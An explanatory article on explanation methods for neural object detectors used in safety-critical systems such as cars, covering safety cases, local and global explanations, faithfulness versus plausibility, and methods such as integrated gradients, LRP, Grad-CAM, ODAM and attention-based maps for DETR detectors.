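# Explaining what perception networks detect, and whether the explanations count as safety evidence

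## Object detectors, safety cases and the two kinds of explanation

An object detector is a program that takes in sensor data, most often a camera image, and returns a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. Makers of cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices build these networks into products in which a missed object can injure or kill someone, so they have to argue, to themselves and to an assessor, that the network is safe enough for its use. This is hard because no engineer wrote the rule by which the network separates a pedestrian from a lamp post, and nobody can read that rule off the numbers. Explanation methods try to recover part of it. Some explain one output on one image,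 while others describe what the network has learned as a whole. An explanation can help an engineer find a fault without being evidence that no faults remain, so its value for a safety argument needs separate examination.

### How a detector produces its output

In an invented example, a car has a forward-facing camera and a network that detects pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. In one frame, a woman walks over a zebra crossing. Two men walk along the pavement, and the nearer man hides most of the other. A boy stands between two parked cars with only his head and shoulders in view.

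The image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. The last layers turn these activations into candidate boxes, a few for each cell of a grid laid over the image. Each candidate has four numbers for its position and size, and one score for each class. A frame yields thousands of candidates, most of them over empty road, walls or sky.

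Ordinary program code then drops every candidate box whose best class score falls below a threshold, say 0.5. Several candidates usually survive around each person, so the code removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the best remaining candidate. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Some newer designs avoid non-maximum suppression by training the network to give one box per object.

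The detector outputs a few detections, each with a box, a class and a confidence score: the woman at 0.91, the nearer man at 0.88, the two parked cars. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) warns against reading the score as the probability that a detection is correct. Many detectors compute the score by dividing a total of 1 among a fixed list of classes, but roads contain things that are not on the list. For instance, many detection datasets contain no electric scooter riders, and a network trained on them would generally classify such a rider as a pedestrian.

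### Why "why this detection?" is several questions

An engineer who asks why the detector marked the woman may want to know why it chose the class "pedestrian" and not "cyclist", and also why the box ends at the woman's knees when her feet are in plain view. An explanation method explains a single number, called the target score. For the class question, the target is one candidate's pedestrian score, and for the box question, it is the coordinate of that candidate's lower edge. The two answers can differ. For example, the woman's head and shoulders might determine the class, while the contrast between her shoes and the road determines the edge.

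Missed objects are harder to explain, because the output contains no detection to start from. The boy and the farther man are both missing from the list of detections, which is the same failure for the car, but they are missing for different reasons. Suppose the best candidate around the boy had a pedestrian score of 0.31 and the threshold removed it. The engineer can take that score as her target and look for whatever kept it low. Now suppose the farther man had a candidate with a score of 0.72, well above the threshold, and non-maximum suppression deleted it as a duplicate of the man in front. The network scored him high enough, so explaining its scores won't reveal the cause, which is in the few lines of ordinary code that remove duplicates.

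Much of the research on explanations avoids these complications by using image classifiers, which give one set of class scores for a whole picture. Abrecht and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their analysis of driving because driving requires locating objects as well as identifying them. To apply an explanation method built for classifiers to a detector, someone must first choose which of the thousands of candidate detections to explain, and which number within it.

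### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, add that the argument must be comprehensive and able to withstand challenge, and that it holds only for one application in one defined operating environment. The same detector may therefore need separate cases for motorways and town streets. Engineers often draw the case as a tree diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal states the main claim, and strategies divide it into smaller goals until each is supported by evidence. The diagram also shows assumptions and context so that reviewers can challenge them.

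For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe in towns, in daylight, below 50 km/h. An engineer could argue for this by going through the known ways the detector can fail. One smaller claim would be that it finds pedestrians as reliably off zebra crossings as on them, and the evidence would be a table of miss rates for both. The argument is the reason why the table, if correct, makes the claim more credible. A picture of a pedestrian with the legs coloured red can serve as evidence only once somebody states which claim it supports and why.

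Zhao and colleagues build their own example around reliability, which they measure as the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen input from its operation:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f_N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot O_p(x)$$

Here $f_N(x)$ is the network's label for input $x$, $f(x)$ is the true label, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability of meeting $x$ in use. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong. This formula fits a classifier. For a detector, somebody must also decide what counts as a failure. A missed person certainly does, but a box that is 20 centimetres too narrow may not. Their diagram also includes interpretability, in a goal for "other properties" that they leave undeveloped and discuss briefly later.

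### From a weakness to a hazard

A neural network can miss a pedestrian because of what it learned, even if every chip works and every line of code matches its specification. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger in an otherwise fault-free system. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch adapt the standard's model of cause and effect to neural networks.

Their chain begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness of the function itself. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns this weakness into a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In their example, the source of the insufficiency is the brittleness of a network that detects traffic signs, meaning that small changes to its input can cause large changes in its output. The triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to exploit this brittleness,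 which someone has put into the scene. The network misses the stop sign, which is the wrong output, and the car may drive through the intersection without stopping, which is the hazard.

The last link does not always hold. In another of their examples, the network encounters a kind of road sign that was not in its training data. If it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

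The pedestrian detector could have a similar chain. Suppose most pedestrians in its training images stood on zebra crossings, so the network learned to raise the pedestrian score when it detects white stripes. The stripes are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the detector is not meant to rely on. The triggering condition is a person crossing on bare asphalt. The detector misses her, and the car fails to brake unless radar or another sensor compensates. Low sun in the camera could cause the same miss, and more training images of people on bare asphalt would not fix that problem. Abrecht and colleagues say they begin with the sources of insufficiencies rather than the wrong outputs because one wrong output can have several causes, each of which needs its own remedy.

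They call these sources safety concerns and list fourteen in four groups. One group stems from the open world, which nobody can specify completely and which changes over time. Another covers data problems, including poor labels, biases and leakage between training and test sets. A third, on analysis and evaluation, includes judging a network by average scores that ignore which errors matter for safety. The last covers characteristics of the networks themselves, including brittleness, unreliable confidence scores and incomprehensibility.

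Incomprehensibility fits Abrecht and colleagues' definition of a concern only loosely, since people's failure to understand a network does not cause it to miss a pedestrian. They include it because of its effect on the safety argument. Engineers once designed by hand the features that a vision system extracted from an image, but a network learns its own in training. Most of these features make no intuitive sense to people, and the network combines them through many non-linear units. A safety argument should identify the sources of error and show what the maker has done about each. If nobody can trace an output back to its source, evaluation is reduced to "mostly statistical tests of a black box".

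Such tests are indispensable, but their overall scores can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a test set has 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 use wheelchairs, and a detector finds 99% of the people on foot but only half of the wheelchair users. Its overall detection rate is 98.9%, a tenth of a percentage point below what it would be if it found wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot. A tester who counts wheelchair users separately will see the problem, but she has to think of doing so, and the same holds for people on bare asphalt. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks may perform equally well by the measure used in training and still have quite different hidden weaknesses. Explanations might help here, because an account of what the network relies on could point to a weakness before a triggering condition exposes it on the road.

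### Two kinds of explanation

An instance-based explanation accounts for a network's output on one input, while a model-based explanation describes what the trained network has learned, or how it behaves, across inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the two formally as "instance-wise explanation" and "model explanation". The network is treated as a function $f$ of $s_1$ input numbers. An instance-wise explanation takes $f$ and an input $x$ and gives another representation of $x$, with at most $s_1$ numbers, that should help a user understand the decision $f(x)$. A model explanation takes $f$ alone and gives a simpler function $g_1$ and a translation $g_2$ from original inputs into inputs for $g_1$, so that $g_1(g_2(x))$ approximates the network's output for any $x$.

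On the pedestrian detector the difference looks like this:

| | Instance-based explanation | Model-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | The network, one frame and one target score, such as the pedestrian score of the box around the woman | The network and usually a collection of images, with no single detection in focus |
| What it returns | For example an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its share in the target score | For example a measure of how much a concept such as "leg" or "crossing stripes" affects the pedestrian class, or a simpler model that imitates the network |
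| A claim it could support | In this frame the woman's legs and torso contributed most to the score of 0.91 | Across these test images, crossing stripes have little effect on pedestrian scores |
| What it leaves open | Every other frame | Whether this frame is an exception |

The safety case needs general claims, which are hard to support with instance-based explanations. One correct map in which the stripes dominate refutes the claim that the detector never relies on stripes, but a thousand maps without stripes do not prove it, since the next frame may differ. After an accident, an instance-based explanation is more useful than an average because the investigator wants to know about one frame. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, a guidance page from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, distinguishes these uses as understanding a system retrospectively,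 to learn what went wrong, and prospectively, to prevent future harm.

Many model-based explanations describe average behaviour over a dataset, as the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out, so they can miss the exceptions, where hazards tend to occur. Stripes could have almost no effect in 99% of frames and decide the outcome in the rest, for instance when fog hides most of the person. It helps to apply the method only to a chosen group of images. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, calls the resulting explanations "cohort" explanations and places them between local and global ones. Pedestrians in fog would be a cohort, but again somebody has to choose that group.

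Some model-based methods work by collecting many instance-based explanations and looking for patterns. Using a model-based explanation to explain a single output is riskier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that if a simple model imitates the network as a whole, an explanation of a single output based on the simple model might not be accurate, because the imitation may be wrong for that output.

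### The same pair under other names

Most authors now call the pair "local" and "global". *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines global methods as showing a model's generalised behaviour and local methods as clarifying the reasons for a specific decision. The terms correspond closely, but not exactly, to instance-based and model-based. Huang and colleagues treat the subject of an explanation and its scope as separate properties, and they classify one method that extracts decision rules as a model explanation with local scope, because each rule holds only in the neighbourhood of an input. They also have a category called information-flow explanation, for work that uses information theory to explain how training shapes a network.

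Some of their classifications are open to argument. They place TCAV, a method that tests how a human-chosen concept affects a class, among the instance-wise explanations. But its score is the fraction of all images of a class for which a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The score therefore describes the network's behaviour over a class of images, which makes TCAV model-based in the sense used here. LIME and SHAP are easier to place. Huang and colleagues exclude them from model explanations because both methods fit a new simple model to the network's behaviour for every input.

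The phrase "model-based" can itself cause more serious confusion. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use "model-based interpretability" for building models that people can understand from the start. They contrast this with "post hoc" methods, which analyse a model after training, and they divide post hoc interpretations into prediction-level (local) and dataset-level (global). Everything that this section calls model-based explanation would be post hoc and dataset-level in their terms. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) still uses "model-based" in their sense, with "inherent" as a synonym.

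One of their examples shows why designing for understanding is attractive. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die within 60 days. The model was essentially a sum of separate curves, one for each patient feature, plus some terms for pairs of features, and anyone could inspect each piece. The researchers found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma actually raises the risk of death, but the asthma patients in the data had received aggressive care and done well as a result. A hospital that used the model to prioritize patients would have ranked those with asthma lower.

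A camera image has millions of pixel values, and a single pixel means nothing by itself, so no comparable sum of readable curves is available. Murdoch and colleagues accept that in settings such as image analysis, complicated models generally predict better but are harder to describe correctly. In line with this, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, found post hoc explanations considerably more popular in research than interpretable models. Work on driving has favoured explanations of single decisions, however, and *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes global explanations as scarce for networks that go directly from sensor data to driving actions.

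### Faithfulness and plausibility

The formal definition of an instance-wise explanation does not require the explanation to be true. A shrunken copy of the photograph meets the definition, because it is "another representation" of the input with fewer numbers, but it reveals nothing about the network. The definition omits faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Murdoch and colleagues use a similar concept, "descriptive accuracy", for the degree to which a method objectively captures the relationships that a model has learned. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person.

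The woman on the crossing shows how an explanation can look right to a person but be wrong about the detector. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the detector does rely on the stripes. When an engineer edits the image to cover the stripes with asphalt but leaves the woman in place, the pedestrian score near her drops from 0.91 to 0.34. When he removes the woman and keeps the stripes, it drops only to 0.78. (Assume that the retouching itself does not disturb the network.) An explanation method then produces a map that highlights the woman in red and leaves the stripes dark. This map is wrong about the detector, though it looks right because a person asked to justify the label would point to the same pixels. A method designed to concentrate its values in the middle of the detected box would produce much the same map for almost any network.

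A faithful map would have highlighted the stripes and looked like a mistake, but it would have exposed the shortcut while there was still time to retrain. For a safety case, a plausible but unfaithful map is worse than no map, because it would reassure a reviewer while leaving the weakness in place.

Published criteria do not always distinguish between the two. Huang and colleagues call an explanation valid if human users would rank it sufficiently high, which is a test of plausibility. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring interpretability as the probability, over inputs encountered in operation, that the explanation is consistent with a human's. The stripe-dependent detector with its plausible but misleading map would score close to perfect on that measure.

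Agreement with human judgement is still informative if it is checked at the right stage. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes first establishing that the explanation method is faithful to networks in general, and only then comparing its results with human labels. Once the method has passed the first step, a map that disagrees with people is evidence about the detector. Before that, an engineer who sees stripes highlighted on the map cannot tell whether the detector or the map is at fault.

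## Explaining one detection from the network's gradients and activations

A neural network is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, so anyone who has its weights can compute how an output score depends on each input pixel or on the activations in between. Several families of explanation methods do this for one detection at a time. They differ mainly in which quantities they combine and at which layer, and a choice that works for a picture of one dog can fail on a street scene with two pedestrians.

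### The plain gradient

Let $y$ be the target score, say the pedestrian score of the candidate box around the woman on the crossing, and let $x_i$ be the value of pixel $i$. The simplest attribution map shows the size of the gradient $\partial y/\partial x_i$ at every pixel, where the gradient is the rate at which $y$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Deep-learning software computes all these gradients in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the pixels.

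The resulting maps tend to be noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, illustrates this with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. From frame to frame, an image classifier's score for "barbell" changed much more slowly than the gradient of that score, so a map based on the gradient would jitter too. A remedy called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, and averages their gradients.

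Averaging doesn't solve a second problem, which is that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel rather than how much the pixel contributed to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. As $x$ grows from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the output to $x$, although $x$ produced the whole rise. A detector can saturate in the same way. If the woman's head and her legs are each enough to bring her score close to its maximum, slightly altering either one barely changes the score, so both stay dark on the map.

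### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around flat regions by adding up gradients along a path. They choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as an all-black image, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$. For a network function $F$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

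In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the woman's candidate scores 0.91 on the real frame and 0.01 on a black image, the pixel attributions sum to 0.90. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over intermediate images, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimate takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

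The choice of baseline matters because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives any pixel that equals the baseline an attribution of exactly 0, whatever the network does with it. With a black baseline, a pedestrian's black coat would receive almost no attribution, even if the detector relied on its dark outline. In a detector, the candidate also has to exist along the whole path. A single-stage model, as *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) calls it, predicts boxes and classes in one step, and each output slot exists for every input. A two-stage model first proposes regions and then classifies each of them. It may not propose the woman's region on a nearly black image, so the engineer has to hold that region fixed.

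Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, a function might return the smaller of two inputs, with both baselines at 0 and the inputs at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one everywhere on the path. Another method switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time, averages the results over every possible order, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

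### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up the score itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the target score as the "relevance" of one output neuron and distributes it backwards. Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, and each neuron $j$ in the layer below, with activation $a_j$, feeds into it through a weight $w_{jk}$. In the basic rule, neuron $j$ receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

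$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

The shares of each $R_k$ add up to $R_k$, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since all the relevance a neuron receives passes to the neurons below.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 has two inputs that contribute +3 and −2.9, their shares are +30 and −29. Practitioners therefore modify the denominator. The epsilon rule, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) sets it out, adds a small constant with the same sign as the sum, which keeps the denominator away from zero but also absorbs some relevance. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. For inputs of +3 and −2 and a relevance of 1, the rules give:

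| Rule | Share of first input | Share of second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with a deliberately large constant of 1 | +1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, with positive weights counted twice | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

All three are legitimate forms of LRP, and engineers commonly use different rules in different layers of one network. An LRP map in a safety file is therefore hard to assess unless the file also records the rules. Bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each neuron, also absorb some of the relevance, so that share never reaches the pixels.

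Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still receive different LRP maps because their internal layers differ. Gradients don't have this problem, because the chain rule gives the same result however the function is split into steps. LRP also needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network, which makes it laborious to set up for a modern detector. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by running LRP over the graph of operations that frameworks such as PyTorch already record to compute gradients.

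Neither conservation nor completeness guarantees faithfulness, because a method that gave every pixel in the frame an equal share of the score would also preserve the total.

### Grad-CAM and its averaging step

A convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever that pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on these channels instead of pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to be the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail.

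Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first takes the gradient of the target score with respect to every activation and averages it over all positions, which gives each channel one weight. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

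The resulting map has the same resolution as the chosen layer, and software enlarges it to cover the image. In the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues mention, that resolution is 14 by 14. They apply the ReLU to keep only features that count in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other classes too.

For some classifiers, averaging the gradients loses nothing. If a network averages each channel over the whole image and then takes a weighted sum to get the class score, every position in a channel has the same gradient, so one number per channel is enough. In a detector, however, the score of one candidate box depends on where things are. The gradient of the woman's score is large around the woman and close to zero around the man on the pavement, and averaging the gradients removes this difference.

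### Two pedestrians on a 2 by 2 grid

A small example makes the effect visible. Let the feature map have four positions, with the woman at the top left, the nearer man at the bottom right and the zebra stripes at the bottom left. Channel 1 responds to people and channel 2 to stripes:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

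The target is the woman's pedestrian score before its conversion to a value between 0 and 1. Its gradients are

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so her score depends on her own position in channel 1 and on the stripes in channel 2. The man has no influence on it. Grad-CAM averages each gradient over four positions, which gives $\alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, and its map is

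$$0.2\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The man is as bright as the woman, although changing him would not affect her score at all. The alternative is to multiply each activation by the gradient at its own position before adding the channels:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \times 4 & 0 \\ 0.4 \times 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

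The man no longer contributes to the total of 4.4, and the stripes account for a little over a quarter of it. If the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, this total is exactly the woman's score.

Averaging can also hide the object itself. Suppose a second person nearby lowers the score for this box, so the gradient of channel 1 at the man's position is −0.8. The average for channel 1 is then zero, and Grad-CAM's map shows only the stripes, at 0.3. An engineer might conclude that the detection depends entirely on the crossing and not on the woman. The element-wise map still gives her 3.2 and the stripes 1.2. It gives the man −3.2, which a final ReLU would turn into 0.

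### ODAM

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, built an explanation method for detectors on this element-wise weighting. Because single gradients are noisy, they first smooth each channel's gradient map with a Gaussian blur $\Phi$, whose width depends on the size of the detected object. For an output number $Y^{(p)}$ of detection $p$, the map is

$$H^{(p)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A^k}\Big) \circ A^k\Big)$$

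where $\circ$ multiplies position by position. The output number can be the class score or any one of the four box coordinates, so a single detection gets up to five maps. In the examples that Zhao and Chan examined, the class maps concentrated on the central parts of the object, and the coordinate maps on its extent. Different detectors also gave different maps for the same object, though all of them detected it with high confidence. A maker who replaces one detector with another can't assume that the old explanations still apply.

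The main tests used FCOS, a one-stage detector, on two datasets: COCO, which contains everyday photographs, and CrowdHuman, which contains crowd scenes. Zhao and Chan compared ODAM with Grad-CAM and with D-RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the detections change. The deletion test replaces pixels with random values, starting with those with the highest values in the map, and tracks how fast the score falls, so a lower result is better. Insertion does the reverse, adding pixels to an empty image, so a higher result is better. The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the map lies inside the correct box. Leakage is the share of the map's total value on objects that falls on the wrong objects. Deletion and insertion results are areas under a curve of percentages, and all other figures are percentages.

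| Method | Deletion, COCO | Insertion, COCO | Pointing game, COCO | Pointing game, CrowdHuman | Leakage, CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7 | 15.7 | 91.4 |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6 | 1.5 | 95.3 |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9 | 95.5 | 56.9 |
| ODAM after special training | 74.45 | 46.66 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 51.3 |

Grad-CAM's results are consistent with the small example. Grad-CAM++ did no better, scoring 26.6% in the pointing game on COCO. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, describe this variant as an improvement for images with several objects of one class, but it still uses one weight per channel. ODAM is also fast, taking about 2 milliseconds per map, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image.

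ODAM's advantage over D-RISE depends on the test. The gap is less than one point on deletion, which tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the score. It is much larger in the pointing game and on leakage, which test whether the map lies on the right object. A faithful map can do badly on either of these two. If a detector relies mainly on the stripes of a zebra crossing to detect a pedestrian, the brightest point of the map should lie on the stripes, and the pointing game counts that as a miss. Leakage ignores the background, but it rises if another person really does affect the score. In the crowd scenes, more than half of the value that ODAM put on people fell on the wrong people. Some of this may be real influence and some may be the method's error, but the leakage figure doesn't show how much is due to each.

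The last row of the table shows the same conflict. Zhao and Chan added two terms to a detector's training objective, one rewarding similar maps for boxes on the same object and the other rewarding different maps for boxes on different objects. The maps became better localized, but the deletion and insertion scores both got slightly worse. Zhao and Chan acknowledge the trade-off and explain that a map can separate objects well only if it leaves out context.

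In the same study, 40 people ranked the maps by how reasonably each explained the detection. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the responses, D-RISE in 35.1% and Grad-CAM in 3.9%, which is evidence of the maps' plausibility.

A more convincing test used the maps to remove duplicate boxes. In the street example, non-maximum suppression deleted the farther man because his box overlapped the nearer man's. Zhao and Chan's version, which they combine with the special training, also compares the two ODAM maps. If the boxes overlap strongly but the maps have a correlation of 0.2 or less, it keeps both boxes. On CrowdHuman, which averages 22.6 people per image, the share of people that FCOS found rose from 93.2% to 95.5%, while the processing time rose from 0.114 to 0.178 seconds per image. The maps evidently contain some information about which person a candidate box belongs to, since using them improved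 the detector's results.

### Choosing the target score

Small changes in how the target score is defined can change what a map explains. Selvaraju and colleagues use the class score before softmax, which converts the scores into values that sum to 1. After softmax, a patch of the image can raise the "pedestrian" value merely by lowering the "cyclist" score. An engineer who wants to know why the detector chose "pedestrian" over "cyclist" can use the difference between the two scores as the target.

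The sign of the target also matters, because Grad-CAM and ODAM discard negative values. FCOS predicts how far each edge of a box lies from a central point, so an ODAM map for the lower edge shows what pushes that edge outwards. If the woman's box ends at her knees, the engineer needs a map of what keeps the edge from extending lower. The engineer can get one by using the negative of the coordinate as the target, which reverses the sign of every gradient before the ReLU.

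The case of the boy between the parked cars needs the same approach. His best candidate detection scored 0.31, and an ordinary ODAM map would show the features that raised the score to that level. With the sign reversed, the map would show what lowered it, perhaps the car door beside him. But the map can only show features that are present, so if the score was low because the cars hid his legs, there may be no region to highlight.

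To explain why a detector missed a pedestrian, a safety engineer first has to find the pedestrian's candidate detection among thousands. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, use a simple rule that would suit this purpose. They specify the class and box of the object they want explained, multiply each candidate's score for that class by its overlap with the box, and take the candidate with the highest product. But their quantitative tests cover only objects that the detector found correctly, with a confidence and an overlap above 0.5, and Zhao and Chan restricted theirs to detections with an overlap above 0.9. The published figures are therefore little evidence of how well gradient methods explain missed pedestrians, the cases a safety engineer most needs to understand.

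### Transformer detectors and the meaning of attention

Many recent detectors use transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. In DETR, the first well-known detector of this type, an encoder performs this exchange, and a decoder then works with a fixed set of "object queries", each of which may become one detection. Through cross-attention, each query assigns every patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and collects the weighted sum of the patches' contents.

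These weights already form a map for each detection, but they don't show how much each patch contributed, because the network multiplies each weight by the patch's content. Suppose a query gives a weight of 0.7 to a patch of road whose content, for the feature that matters, has the value 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 to the woman's legs, with the value 5. The road contributes 0.07 and the legs contribute 1.5, but a map of the weights shows the road as more than twice as important. After several encoder layers, the content at the woman's position may also include information from the stripes beneath her. The network also has skip connections, which carry information past the attention step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the further problem that different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions, so the output doesn't determine a unique attention map.

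Attention rollout is a partial solution. It averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, and multiplies the results across layers. This tracks how information mixes between patches, but it treats the network as if it were linear. The calculation doesn't use a target score, so every class gets the same map.

Relevance methods bring the target back in. One group extends LRP to transformers and passes the score backwards through the attention steps and skip connections. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes the aim as preserving the total relevance on the way. A later method, from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), also covers detectors such as DETR. It starts with each patch fully relevant to itself and with no relevance between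 patches and queries. At each self-attention layer it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the layer's parallel attention units, called heads:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{m=1}^{h}\max\big(0,\ \nabla A_m \circ A_m\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $h$ is the number of heads, and $R$ is the table of relevances. A similar update carries relevance from the patches to the queries at each cross-attention layer. An attention weight with no effect on the target has a gradient of zero, so it contributes nothing to the relevances, however large it is.

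In EIVE, Xiang and colleagues instead use the decoder's cross-attention, without gradients. They argue that each query in a DETR-type detector corresponds to one object, so its attention is already specific to that object. They take the chosen query's attention map from each of the six decoder layers and fuse the maps in a way that favours regions bright in every layer. They tested this on five detectors and three datasets. The figures below are for Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and the scores are fractions.

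| Method | Insertion, class score (higher is better) | Deletion, class score (lower is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.212 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| ODAM | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.648 | 0.54 |
| D-RISE | 0.171 | 0.142 | 0.458 | 16.0 |
| EIVE | 0.235 | 0.156 | 0.998 | 0.37 |

EIVE clearly outperforms both ODAM and D-RISE on insertion and in the pointing game but does slightly worse than both on deletion. Removing the regions that EIVE highlights lowers the score less than removing those that D-RISE highlights. Xiang and colleagues suggest that methods like D-RISE mark broader areas, including context, so deleting them suppresses more evidence. This result would also be expected if the encoder had moved evidence from the surroundings into the patches on the object. The decoder's attention would then fall on the woman even though part of her score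 came from the stripes. EIVE also gives the same kind of map for the class and for every edge of the box, because the attention weights are computed without a target score.

The paper also uses attention to study errors. When DETR labelled a person as a bed, its attention had spread to a quilt, a pillow and a wooden board. The paper shows only a few such cases and doesn't test whether removing the pillow would correct the label.

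A third approach changes the detector so that it computes its class scores from something people can inspect. In *PIEDet*, Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026) object that explanations computed after a prediction play no part in it, so they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Their detector compares the features at each position with a learned prototype for each class and uses the resulting map of matches in its classification. On three datasets with poor light or fog, this raised a standard accuracy measure by 1.6% to 4.8% over the baseline detector. But the map shows matches for a whole class, so two pedestrians appear in it together, as they do with Grad-CAM. It also doesn't explain the box coordinates, which a separate branch of the network computes.

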